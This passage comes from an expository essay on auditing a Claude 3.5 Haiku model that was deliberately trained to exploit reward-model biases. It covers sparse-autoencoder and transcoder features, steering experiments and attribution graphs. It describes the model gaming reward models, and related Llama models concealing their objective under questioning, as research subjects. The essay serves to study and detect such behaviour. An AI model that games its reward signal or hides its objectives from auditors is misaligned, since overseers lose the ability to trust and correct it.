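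Marks and colleagues go further in their summary for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They write that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. They conclude that they can be confident the model exploits the test biases to get a high score.

The exploitation rates cannot establish that, because the documents link the behaviours in other ways. The documents present nearly all of the behaviours as items on one list from Oxford, and they describe chatbots that learn to exploit them. A model could add a rhyme without aiming for a score, either because it has learned to do the things on the list or because it imitates the chatbots in the documents.

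The in-prompt test counts against the idea that the model merely follows the Oxford list, since the new preferences are not on it. Imitation is harder to rule out, because a model that has learned that chatbots do what reward models favour, and behaves like such a chatbot, will also follow a preference it has just read about. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this ambiguity in their own experiments by writing documents that describe what a grader rewards but never how AI models respond.

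They also found that a model can follow one party's preferences while trying to please another. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents stating that European law required a certain style of Python code. The model adopted the style, reasoning that OpenAI's leadership would want it to comply with the law. Similarly, a chatbot whose only goal is to help its users might adopt the features reward models favour because it assumes users like them too.

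The Haiku documents make that reading less likely, because they state repeatedly that users dislike the favoured behaviours. Højmark and colleagues test this more strictly. They train two copies of a model on documents in which the grader and the user want opposite things, swap the preferences between the copies, and measure whose preferences each copy follows. Marks and colleagues did not run this kind of comparison on the Haiku model. Their results show that its replies depend on its training documents about reward models, but a model that pursues high scores and one that imitates score-seeking chatbots could have the same exploitation rates.

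## Sparse-autoencoder features that respond to both descriptions and examples of the biases

If the Haiku model puts chocolate in an omelette because of what it learned from the documents, its internal activity while it processes the recipe should overlap with its activity while it reads about the chocolate bias, even though the recipe never mentions reward models. Marks and colleagues looked for this overlap with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

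### The SAE and the labels on its features

The SAE has one million features and decomposes the residual stream at the middle layer of the finished Haiku model. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

Marks and colleagues trained the SAE on the model's activations over 4.5 million text sequences. Ordinary pretraining data made up 99.99% of these, and the other 0.01%, about 450 sequences, came from the synthetic documents about the biases. One sequence could hold several documents. The corpus included none of the biased conversations from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the SAE did not learn its features from them.

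The labels come from the passages in the corpus on which each feature is most active. An RM-bias feature might respond only to the documents' style, since a single language model wrote them all and reused invented names such as "Carlos Mendoza". Marks and colleagues think this is unlikely, based on the pattern of the features' activity.

A feature's top texts don't show which relevant texts it fails to respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling each feature's top texts, then checked whether the feature was active on them. The average feature responded to 92–94% of the new passages in SAEs with 65,000 features, and to 85–87% in SAEs with a million. An RM-bias feature may therefore respond to some passages about the biases and miss others that look just as relevant.

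A feature can also have a readable label without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, automated tests rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. The features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few words, so an RM-bias feature is probably not of this kind. Even so, its label is weak evidence that the model uses it when writing a reply.

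Researchers found the first RM-bias feature in a blind test, in which Marks and colleagues asked teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them how it had been trained. One auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features active on it, and within 90 minutes found one that led the auditor to the synthetic documents.

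### Feature ranks on six biased replies

An auditor can't read the texts that most activate each of a million features, so it matters how near the top of a ranked list the RM-bias features appear. Marks and colleagues ranked features by their activation on a given text, using either the activation at one selected token or the sum over all tokens.

The choice of token can greatly affect how long the search takes. The auditor looked at the full stop at the end of the sentence and went through almost 200 features before finding the right one, but would have found it much sooner by looking at the word "behaviors". In the SAE that Marks and colleagues trained after the test, one RM-bias feature ranks 6th at that word and 37th when summed over the sentence.

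A sentence about an AI model's worrying behaviour covers a similar subject to the documents, so it is not very surprising that the features are active on it. Marks and colleagues also tested six short conversations in which the assistant shows a bias and nobody mentions reward models. In one, a user asks what wedding rings are made of, and the assistant's answer includes "gold (atomic number 79)". In another, the assistant's three-ingredient omelette contains eggs, cheese and a bit of chocolate.

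The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked RM-bias feature, which may differ between entries. A dash means no RM-bias feature was in the top 100.

| Biased reply | Kind of bias | Rank at one selected token | Rank by sum over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the atomic number of gold | Train | 13 | 18 |
| Puts chocolate in an omelette | Train | 20 | 18 |
| Ends a Portuguese answer with an exclamation mark | Train | – | 40 |
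| Adds rhymes about the task to a poem | Test | – | 51 |
| Uses colour words in a Spanish story | Test | – | 62 |
| Compliments the user in Chinese | Test | – | 27 |

When features are ranked by their activation summed over all tokens, every reply has an RM-bias feature among its top 62 out of a million. This includes the three replies that show test biases, although the fine-tuning data contained almost no examples of those biases.

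RM-bias features rank less highly at a single token. An RM-bias feature is in the top 100 for only two replies, both of which show train biases. In the wedding-ring conversation, one RM-bias feature is inactive at the selected token but ranks 18th by its sum, so its activity must come from elsewhere in the conversation.

That makes the sums harder to interpret, because some RM-bias features are active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in nearly every conversation, biased or not. The table has no row for an unbiased reply, such as an omelette recipe without chocolate, so it's unclear how much of each rank comes from the biased text and how much from the presence of the assistant.

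### The objection that the features only detect talk about AI

Marks and colleagues first took the auditor's discovery as a sign that the SAE had uncovered hidden knowledge, meaning something the model has learned but does not disclose. They later noticed a simpler explanation, which is that the feature might respond to any discussion of misbehaving AI. Such a feature would be active on both the auditor's sentence and the synthetic documents, because both describe an AI model with unwanted behaviours.

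The researchers tested this with semantic search, which finds texts similar in meaning to a query. A small embedding model, with about 600 million parameters, converted the query and every document in the corpus into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then ranked the documents by how similar their lists were to the query's. Since only about 1 document in 10,000 was synthetic, a random ordering would place the first synthetic document at around position 10,000.

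The highest-ranked synthetic document came 20th when the query was the auditor's sentence, and one came 6th when the query was "AI model". The embedding model had no access to the Haiku model, so its results can't have revealed anything hidden in that model. An embedding search, which takes far less compute than an SAE, would have led the auditor to the same documents.

Semantic search also worked for several plain descriptions of biases. A synthetic document was the top result for a query about always writing numbers with decimal places, and for another about giving chemical elements with numbers in brackets. The query "Recommending popular movies" returned a synthetic document in 32nd place. Queries about the extra rhymes in poems failed, as did a keyword search for "poem" together with "meta".

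Searching the corpus usually failed when the query was an example of biased behaviour instead of a description, unless the example mentioned AI. In their Alignment Forum post, Marks and colleagues illustrate this with an omelette recipe. Searching with the recipe returns other recipes, because nothing in its wording concerns reward models. The SAE features active on the recipe, however, include RM-bias features as well as cooking features.

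This answers the simple form of the objection well. An omelette recipe is not about AI, so a feature that detects only text about AI should stay inactive on it. Something else must connect the recipe to the documents, and the Haiku model's training is the obvious candidate.

But an SAE can do better than an embedding search without having found hidden knowledge. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to search collections of text for particular properties. It matched or beat ordinary embeddings, even though the Llama model had no special knowledge of the texts. SAE features can separate properties that an embedding blends together, and this alone can make them better at finding certain similarities.

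The biased replies and the documents might have oddity in common. Many of the biases involve something out of place, such as an atomic number in an answer about jewellery, and the documents describe these additions as inappropriate. Another team in the blind test found a feature that was active when the model turned abruptly to a biased behaviour, such as recommending films at the end of an answer. Many similar features were also active at changes of topic. Some RM-bias features could therefore be responding to oddity rather than to anything about reward models.

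Oddity is a less convincing explanation for the Portuguese and Chinese replies. An exclamation mark after a fact about the Pacific Ocean isn't very strange, and neither is telling someone who asks for a joke that they are funny, but RM-bias features still rank 40th and 27th on these replies.

Running the same SAE on the original Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for the six conversations could help distinguish between these explanations. A feature that only detects oddity should be active there too, while one that depends on knowledge of the biases should be much less active. Marks and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the evidence for hidden knowledge is good but incomplete.

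### Measuring a feature's influence on the reply

A feature can be active on a reply without influencing it. Marks and colleagues therefore changed the features one at a time and measured how the probability of the biased text changed. For a prompt $P$, a completion $C$ and a feature $f$, they define the steering effect at scale $\alpha$ as

$$SE_\alpha(f; C \mid P) = \log p\big(C \mid P;\ \mathrm{do}[f = (1+\alpha)f(P)]\big) - \log p\big(C \mid P;\ \mathrm{do}[f = (1-\alpha)f(P)]\big)$$

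Here $f(P)$ is the feature's normal activation, and "do" marks the value the researchers steer it to. The first term measures how likely the completion is with the feature amplified, and the second how likely it is with the feature reduced. A positive result means the feature promotes the completion. The researchers leave all other features unchanged, along with the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

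At scale 1, the researchers compare a run with the feature at twice its normal value to one with the feature at zero. At scale 4, they compare runs at five times and minus three times the normal value. The toy example from the introduction shows how much larger the second intervention is. In that example, the activation was $(2.2,\ 2.0,\ 2.3)$, and a "reward-model errors" feature with direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ was active at strength 3.

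| Scale | Amplified feature | Activation | Reduced feature | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | (2.2, 3.8, 4.7) | 0 | (2.2, 0.2, −0.1) |
| 4 | 15 | (2.2, 9.2, 11.9) | −9 | (2.2, −5.2, −7.3) |

If the model writes "chocolate" with a probability of 30% when the feature is amplified and 10% when it is reduced, the steering effect is $\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.10 \approx 1.1$. If the probabilities are swapped, the effect is about −1.1.

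The intervention multiplies the feature's normal activation, so it changes a strongly active feature more than a weakly active one and leaves an inactive feature unchanged. A ranking by steering effect therefore partly repeats the ranking by activation, but it also adds new information. On the poem, the highest-placed RM-bias feature ranks 51st by summed activation but 4th by steering effect at scale 1.

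Marks and colleagues ranked the features both by steering effect and by the absolute value of that effect, which is its size regardless of sign. The next table gives the highest rank of any RM-bias feature for the same six replies. A dash again means that none was in the top 100.

| Biased text | Kind of bias | Effect, scale 1 | Effect, scale 4 | Absolute effect, scale 1 | Absolute effect, scale 4 |
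|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number of gold | Train | 63 | – | – | 63 |
| Chocolate in an omelette | Train | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Portuguese exclamation mark | Train | – | – | – | 16 |
| Rhymes about the task | Test | 4 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Spanish colour words | Test | – | 17 | – | 30 |
| Chinese compliment | Test | – | – | 3 | 3 |

The results are clearest for the omelette and the poem, where, at both scales, an RM-bias feature is among the ten that most strongly promote the biased text. The poem is better evidence about the role of the documents, because the extra rhymes are a test bias. For the Spanish colour words, another test bias, an RM-bias feature ranks 17th at scale 4.

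### Effects with the wrong sign

Some RM-bias features have negative effects, meaning that amplifying them makes the biased behavior less likely than reducing them does. No RM-bias feature is among the 100 that most promote the Chinese compliment, but one has the third-largest absolute effect on it. A positive effect that large would have put the feature among those 100, so the effect must be negative. By the same reasoning, the high-ranking RM-bias features for the exclamation mark and the atomic number also have negative effects at scale 4.

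This is the opposite of what we would expect if the features represent knowledge of what reward models favour and the model acts on it. Marks and colleagues call the sign of the effect "often pathological" and write that they don't yet understand why.

The size of the intervention might be part of the cause. An SAE never produces negative feature activations, so setting a feature to minus three times its normal value puts the model in a state it may never otherwise reach. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the effect on the Chinese compliment is already negative at scale 1, where the researchers only double the feature or switch it off.

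Other work makes the wrong signs less surprising but doesn't explain these particular ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates input features, which detect patterns in the input text, from output features, which directly influence the words the model generates. Amplifying one feature that responds to the word "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Researchers identify RM-bias features by the text they respond to, which doesn't guarantee that the features will steer the output in a matching direction.

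The effect of a feature can also depend on the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Few features had a consistent effect. An RM-bias feature could similarly make a model more likely to add chocolate to a recipe but less likely to give a compliment in Chinese.

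Marks and colleagues expected a different method for tracing causes inside the model to avoid the problem. In later circuit experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, inhibiting reward-model-bias features did make biased replies less common.

### Settings chosen after the fact

Ranking features by absolute effect at scale 4 puts an RM-bias feature in the top 100 for all six replies. Each of the other three rankings does so for three replies. Marks and colleagues chose the absolute value and the larger scale after seeing which settings worked, and they warn that the same choices might not work elsewhere.

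Trying several settings is unlikely to have produced these results by luck alone. A feature picked at random from a million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the top 100. The actual chance of a high rank is greater, because most features are inactive on a short text, which leaves fewer to outrank, and because any of several RM-bias features could rank highly. Even so, repeated single-digit ranks would be very unlikely by chance.

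The ranking's use of absolute values is a more serious limitation, because it treats a feature that suppresses a compliment as equal to one that promotes it. The ranking therefore supports the claim that RM-bias features influence all six replies, but not that they cause all six biases. The Alignment Forum post describes the features as causally responsible for the chocolate in the omelette, and the table supports this. The same claim would be too strong for the atomic number, the exclamation mark and the Chinese compliment.

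There is also some doubt about what we can conclude about SAEs in general from successful interventions. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs in which they restricted either the features' directions or their activity to random values. On a standard test of changing a model's output by editing features, these scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A feature can therefore be useful for changing a model's behaviour without being a unit that the model uses.

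Marks and colleagues also note that steering can link a behaviour to training data. An auditor who finds that a feature affects whether the model adds chocolate to a recipe can read the texts that activate the feature most strongly and find documents about the chocolate bias. This link is indirect because a feature that responds to certain documents might have developed even without them. The model trained without the documents barely acquired the test biases, which is better evidence that the documents were responsible.

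### The effect of training the SAE on the documents

The SAE's training corpus included the documents that the auditors needed to find. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the features easier to learn than in a realistic audit, where there may be no text stating the model's objective.

An SAE has a limited number of features and uses them for the patterns that most help it reconstruct its training data. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on broad data therefore capture the most common patterns and miss finer ones, while SAEs trained on a single field, in this case medicine, learn more specific features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts for a similar reason. Without the synthetic documents, the SAE might have had only a general feature for problems with AI and none for the individual biases.

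The documents also help researchers label features. If the researchers had searched for the same feature's top texts in a corpus without the documents, they might have found ordinary articles about machine learning and looked no further. The feature would be just as active on the omelette recipe, but they would have no reason to connect it with chocolate.

The SAEs that the teams used in the blind test had trained on a mixture of 96.6% pretraining data, 0.4% fine-tuning conversations and 3% conversations from reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues later found that leaving out the conversations gave better RM-bias features, which surprised them because the conversations were such a small part of the data. They suggest that text in chat format may lead an SAE to merge several distinct features of the assistant into one general "assistant" feature.

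The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 features in each SAE, only 30% were shared. If Marks and colleagues trained their SAE again, the ranks in both tables would probably change. The existence of RM-bias features seems more secure, because the auditor found one with a crosscoder, a related tool trained on the conversations as well, and the later SAE contained at least two.

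Training the SAE on the documents does not easily explain why the features are active on biased replies. That training can lead the SAE to learn a feature for the biases, but whether the feature is active on a biased reply such as an omelette recipe depends on the Haiku model's activations. The SAE's corpus included none of the biased training conversations, so it could not have learned the connection from them. The documents in the corpus are therefore more likely to have made the connection easier to find than to have created it.

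In the Llama replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE trained on neither the documents nor the biased replies and found a feature active on both, although it also responds to unrelated technical text. Such SAEs have been less useful in broader tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor various tools for identifying hidden behaviours in 56 models. A standard SAE, which had not been trained on the models' special training data, helped little with any type of model, including those that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. The auditor did best with tools that automatically sent the model many varied prompts and returned its replies.

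## Why the features are active whenever the model speaks as the assistant

The RM-bias feature that ranks 18th in the wedding-ring conversation is usually active before the assistant has written anything.

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with a short marker at the start of each user or assistant turn. The model writes its reply by continuing the text after the assistant's marker. Marks and colleagues suspected that a model stores information about the assistant's character at this marker. To look for it, they listed the SAE features that were active there in more than 90% of 100 ordinary conversations, each with a single user message.

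Only 83 of the million features met this condition. Two of them were RM-bias features: the one from the wedding-ring conversation, active in 96% of the conversations, and another active in 91%. The researchers thought of this test only after noticing that an RM-bias feature was often active at the marker, so the result doesn't confirm a prediction. It is still surprising, because the marker shares no wording with documents about an Oxford study.

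### The same questions with and without the chat format

Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer case with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They trained a CLT with 10 million features on the finished Haiku model, using pretraining text that included the synthetic documents but no conversations. One of its features represents the invented study. In pretraining text, this feature is active almost only on passages that mention the study or the biases it describes.

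The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each once as a user's message in a conversation, followed by the assistant's marker, and once as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 conversations but on only one of the plain texts, "Write a poem about a rainy day in Paris." This exception makes some sense, since one of the biases concerns poems.

A hundred prompts are enough to establish such a large difference. If the feature were active in only 97% of conversations like these, there would be about a 5% chance of finding it in all 100. The counts don't measure how strongly the feature was active. The prompts were also all short opening messages, so the results could differ in long conversations.

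Lindsey and colleagues found five more features that seemed related to the biases. The passages that most activated these features were harder to interpret, so the researchers relied on three kinds of evidence:

- The features directly promoted words connected with particular biases, such as encouraging people to vote, recommending safe drinking water, telling the user to call 9-1-1 or giving a country's population.
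- Some of the passages that most activated them mentioned RM biases.
- In attribution graphs, they received strong input from the feature for the invented study.

The table shows how many of the 100 prompts activated each feature.

| Feature | In a conversation | As plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Invented study | 100 | 1 |
| Related feature 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Related feature 2 | 19 | 1 |
| Related feature 3 | 68 | 0 |
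| Related feature 4 | 92 | 0 |
| Related feature 5 | 100 | 3 |

The related features add less evidence than six similar rows might suggest. The researchers chose them partly because the study feature activates them, and the study feature is active in every conversation, so we would expect them to be active in many conversations too. But they aren't copies of the study feature, since one was inactive in 32 of the conversations and another in 81.

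### What the plain-text control rules out

The wording is the same in both versions, so the subject of a question can't explain the difference. The control also shows that the study feature isn't active on all text. If it were, its activity in conversations would be uninformative.

The study feature is almost never active on pretraining text, even though that text contains plenty of discussion of AI. This is also evidence against the objection that such features only detect talk about AI. The objection is stronger for the five related features, whose labels are less certain.

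The control doesn't show which part of the chat format matters. The feature might depend on the assistant's marker, the user's marker or the presence of a dialogue between any two speakers. Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing an interview between two people, or a conversation in which the marker names a different character. The attribution graphs give some indirect evidence that it matters who is speaking, because the RM-bias features receive most of their input from features related to human–assistant dialogue and AI.

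The tools could also be part of the explanation. Neither the SAE nor the CLT was trained on the model's conversations, so each can represent these unfamiliar activations only with the features it already has, some of which may be a poor match. The agreement between the two tools doesn't remove this concern, because both have the same gap in their training data.

A poor match is probably not the whole explanation. With millions of features available, a feature for one invented study would be unlikely to describe the chat format best unless the model's activations in the two settings overlapped. Inhibiting the RM-bias features also makes biased replies less common, which suggests that the model uses what those features represent. As with the SAE, applying the CLT to the original Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a more direct test.

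### The explanation from fine-tuning

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the concept of RM biases is "baked in" to the model's representation of conversations with the assistant. They say the model recalls the concept whenever it produces the assistant's side of a conversation, even when no bias is relevant. They sometimes describe the model as "thinking" (their quotation marks) about the biases all the time, based on the measured activity of certain features.

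Lindsey and colleagues think the model most likely formed this link during fine-tuning (both supervised and reinforcement learning). Because the train biases apply under such different conditions, the model could have learned to recall the study separately for each of them. They suggest that training instead favoured recalling it in every conversation and letting the topic determine which bias applies, because this was the simplest solution available.

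The ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a precedent. When someone asks it in a conversation which sport the fictitious Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When it continues the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answers pickleball. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to features for being unable to answer. These receive direct input from features that are active in conversations generally, so the model declines by default in a conversation. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for the familiar name suppress the default and the model answers basketball.

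Fine-tuning had taught the assistant not to guess, apparently by connecting the chat format to a default response. A similar connection between the chat format and RM biases is therefore plausible. The precedent also shows that a feature active by default in conversations may represent a habit or background knowledge about the assistant rather than a goal.

This explanation fits the evidence, but Lindsey and colleagues infer it from the finished model. They did not observe the link forming.

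### Whether the link is older

The documents could have created the link before the model was trained to exploit the biases. They are about chatbots, and the model had been fully trained as an assistant before it was trained on them, so it could attach the information to its existing representation of the assistant. Such a representation may not require chat training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in several models' activations that measures how strongly a model is operating as its default assistant. The direction is also present in models that have only been pretrained, where it mainly promotes helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches.

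The obvious test is to repeat the 100-prompt comparison on the model after mid-training alone. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues report doing this, and nobody seems to have published the result for the Llama version either. Sheshadri and colleagues examined SAE features at the assistant's marker, but mainly in the final Llama model.

The Llama model would talk about the biases under persistent automated questioning after mid-training, before it had learned to exploit them. It could therefore draw on this knowledge when it spoke as the assistant. But the questions were designed to elicit that knowledge, so this doesn't show that the relevant features would also be active on an unrelated request, such as one for a soup recipe.

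*When Are Concealment Features Learned?*, by the independent researcher James Hoffend, comes closest to providing the missing measurement. Hoffend tracked four SAE features across the Llama model's three stages of training: mid-training, training to exploit the biases, and training to resist questioning. For each feature, he calculated how much more active it was on replies that concealed the model's objective than on replies that confessed it.

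| SAE feature | After mid-training | After training to exploit biases | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in the original model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Deflecting with appreciation | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Deflecting with a stock self-description | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Reverses direction during training | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The difference for one feature was largest after mid-training, while the differences for the two deflection features became substantial only in the last stage. Training on documents alone can therefore change how features respond to an assistant's replies, and later training can change those responses again. Both accounts of the RM-bias features remain possible, and these results favour neither.

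Hoffend's method also can't detect activity caused by the chat format. He ran the model on the text of the replies alone, without the preceding conversation, and averaged the activations over the whole reply before applying the SAE. The four features also concern concealment, which is different from representing the biases.

For the Haiku model, the document tag is some evidence against an early link, because it was meant to keep the documents separate from other text. The low exploitation rates after mid-training are weaker evidence, because a feature can be active without affecting a reply. The study feature might already have been active in every conversation after mid-training, and later training might only have connected it to the replies. If so, Lindsey and colleagues would be right that the concept is part of the model's representation of the assistant, but wrong about when it was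 added.

### Traces of narrow training

Another possibility is that constant activity is a side effect of training a model on a large amount of very similar text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines this effect in 33 models that researchers had trained for unusual purposes. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, six had been trained to keep a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

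The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the special training. They calculated the average difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. If the training had affected only how a model handles the relevant subject, this average should contain little recognisable content.

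The researchers converted the differences into the words they most resembled. Depending on the type of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the special training. The researchers also added the differences to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist this way, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

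An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models worked out the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can predict the examples better by representing cake baking all the time. To test this, they removed the trace and measured how well the model predicted text. They replaced only the part of the activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$:

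$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\,T}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part along $\bar{\delta}$, which comes from the original model, and $I-P$ keeps everything else from the trained one. This replacement worsened predictions of the special training documents in all three models tested. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions of ordinary web text, as we would expect if the trace were overfitting. The web text result was unclear for the Gemma model, where even replacing unrelated directions made predictions worse.

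Mixing ordinary web text into the 40,000 synthetic training documents greatly reduced the traces. Adding just 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker, and with 80,000 the effect of adding the differences to the activations was close to the normal level in all three models. However, the models also adopted the false facts less fully. This was most noticeable in a small Llama model, where 4,000 web texts removed the traces but also weakened the model's adoption of the facts.

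### A trace that depends on the chat format

The Haiku model was not one of the 33, but its training was similarly narrow, so the constant activity of its features for the invented study is the kind of result we would expect given Minder and colleagues' work.

The plain-text control is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that training on the documents made the model represent the study all the time. If it had, the study feature should have been active on the plain prompts, but it was inactive on 99 of the 100. The traces that Minder and colleagues found, by contrast, do appear on unrelated web text.

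However, the control can't exclude a weaker trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues compared each model with its original version, so they could detect a small shift that affects all text. Lindsey and colleagues trained their CLT on the finished model alone, and a CLT's constant offset can account for a shift that is always present, without any feature representing it.

The control also doesn't rule out an effect of the later training, which was almost entirely in the chat format. If representing RM biases whenever it spoke as the assistant helped the model do better on those conversations, it might have learned to do so only in conversations. The study feature would then be active in conversations and inactive on plain text, as Lindsey and colleagues observed. Many of the fine-tuning conversations exploited no train bias, so they were less uniform than the documents, but a model trying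 to earn a high score had written all of the replies.

This version is very close to Lindsey and colleagues' own explanation. In both, the model constantly represents the biases because that is an easy way to do well on its training data. The activity can be a trace of training and still have a function, since the traces helped Minder and colleagues' models predict their training documents, and the RM-bias features influence the Haiku model's replies. The two explanations differ on how far the result would generalise to a model that acquired an objective from more varied training.

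Minder and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Their method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. When they compared specially trained chat models with versions that had no chat training, the difference still mostly reflected the special training. They conclude that the traces in such models are unrealistically strong, and they recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the special training. Retraining the Haiku model with many ordinary conversations mixed in would show whether it could learn the test biases without representing the study in every conversation.

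The answer would matter for auditing because Lindsey and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for a model's most ingrained characteristics by inspecting the features tied to conversations with the assistant. This can reveal something about an ordinary chatbot, such as its default to decline unfamiliar questions, but that default applies to a large share of what people ask. An objective learned from a small part of varied training data might be active only when it is relevant, and an auditor who looked only at the assistant's marker would then miss it.

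## Three traced examples of the features leading to biased replies

Some RM-bias features are active in every conversation that researchers tested, but the Haiku model doesn't apply every bias in every reply. Something else in the conversation must determine which bias it applies. To find out what, Lindsey and colleagues traced three biased replies: an extra rhyme after a one-line poem, a reminder to call 9-1-1 after a list of law schools, and "Chocolate" as the best ingredient for a soup. They built an attribution graph for one word of each reply, then inhibited the RM-bias features in the model itself and checked whether the reply changed.

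### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in detail. It relies on the CLT, in which a feature is active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. The CLT estimates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ by adding up the contributions of the active features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

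Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ converts them into a contribution to the output at layer $\ell$.

Replacing the MLP outputs with these estimates gives a working but not very accurate language model. In a test on a small 18-layer research model, the version using the best CLT predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The test excluded words that were easy to predict. Errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

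For each prompt, researchers therefore add error terms for whatever the CLT fails to reproduce. They also take the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep activations in a stable range, from the original model's run and hold them fixed. The corrected stand-in then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt, but it may still compute them differently.

Freezing these parts reduces the direct influence of one feature on another to simple arithmetic. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a fixed weight $w_{s \to t}$ connects it to a target feature $t$, then

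$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The number $A_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection in the graph, and $h_t$ is the target's total input.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target feature for adding something to a finished text has a threshold of 2. An RM-bias feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, and a poetry feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8. The total is 2.3, so the target feature is active. In a conversation about the weather, the poetry feature would be inactive and the total would be only 1.5, so the target feature would be inactive too. A feature that is always active can therefore have an effect only in certain conversations.

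Researchers build the graph by choosing one word of the output and working backwards. They calculate which features raised or lowered that word's score, then which features influenced those, and so on until they reach the words of the prompt. The graph also includes error terms, but these have no inputs, so researchers can't trace them back any further.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, and most of them hardly matter. Researchers prune the graph by estimating each node's influence on the chosen word along paths of every length. If $M$ is the matrix of connection strengths, without their signs and scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, the total influence is

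$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The term $M$ covers direct connections, $M^2$ covers two-step paths, and so on. Keeping only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller.

Finally, researchers group features with similar roles under labels such as "poetry" or "RM biases". They do this by hand, because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried worked well enough. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before measuring the effects of inhibition, so they couldn't adjust the groups to improve those results.

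Researchers then test the finished graph by inhibiting groups of features in the original model.

### A rhyme after a one-line poem

When asked for a one-line poem, the Haiku model writes a line about roses and violets, then starts a new paragraph with "And now". These words begin a rhyme the user didn't request, which is a test bias. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "And".

The chat format activates features related to AI and to dialogue between a human and an assistant. These features provide most of the input to the RM-bias features. The RM-bias features and a group of poetry features together activate several groups of features for adding something to a text that seems complete. Two of those groups make "And now" more likely.

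Inhibiting the RM-bias features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. The model adds such a rhyme in 85% of samples, but that figure probably measures something different from the 48%. The 85% is the share of complete replies with an added rhyme, whatever poem comes before it and however the rhyme begins. The 48% appears to be the probability of continuing one particular poem with a specific wording that starts with "And", so it would not include an extra rhyme introduced with "Here's". The results therefore don't show that inhibition reduced the habit from 85% to 12%.

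The graph covers only the word "And". It helps explain why the model keeps writing after the poem is finished, but not why it adds a rhyme about the task rather than, say, a note on the history of poetry. Researchers would need to trace later words in the reply to explain that.

### Emergency calls and voting after a list of law schools

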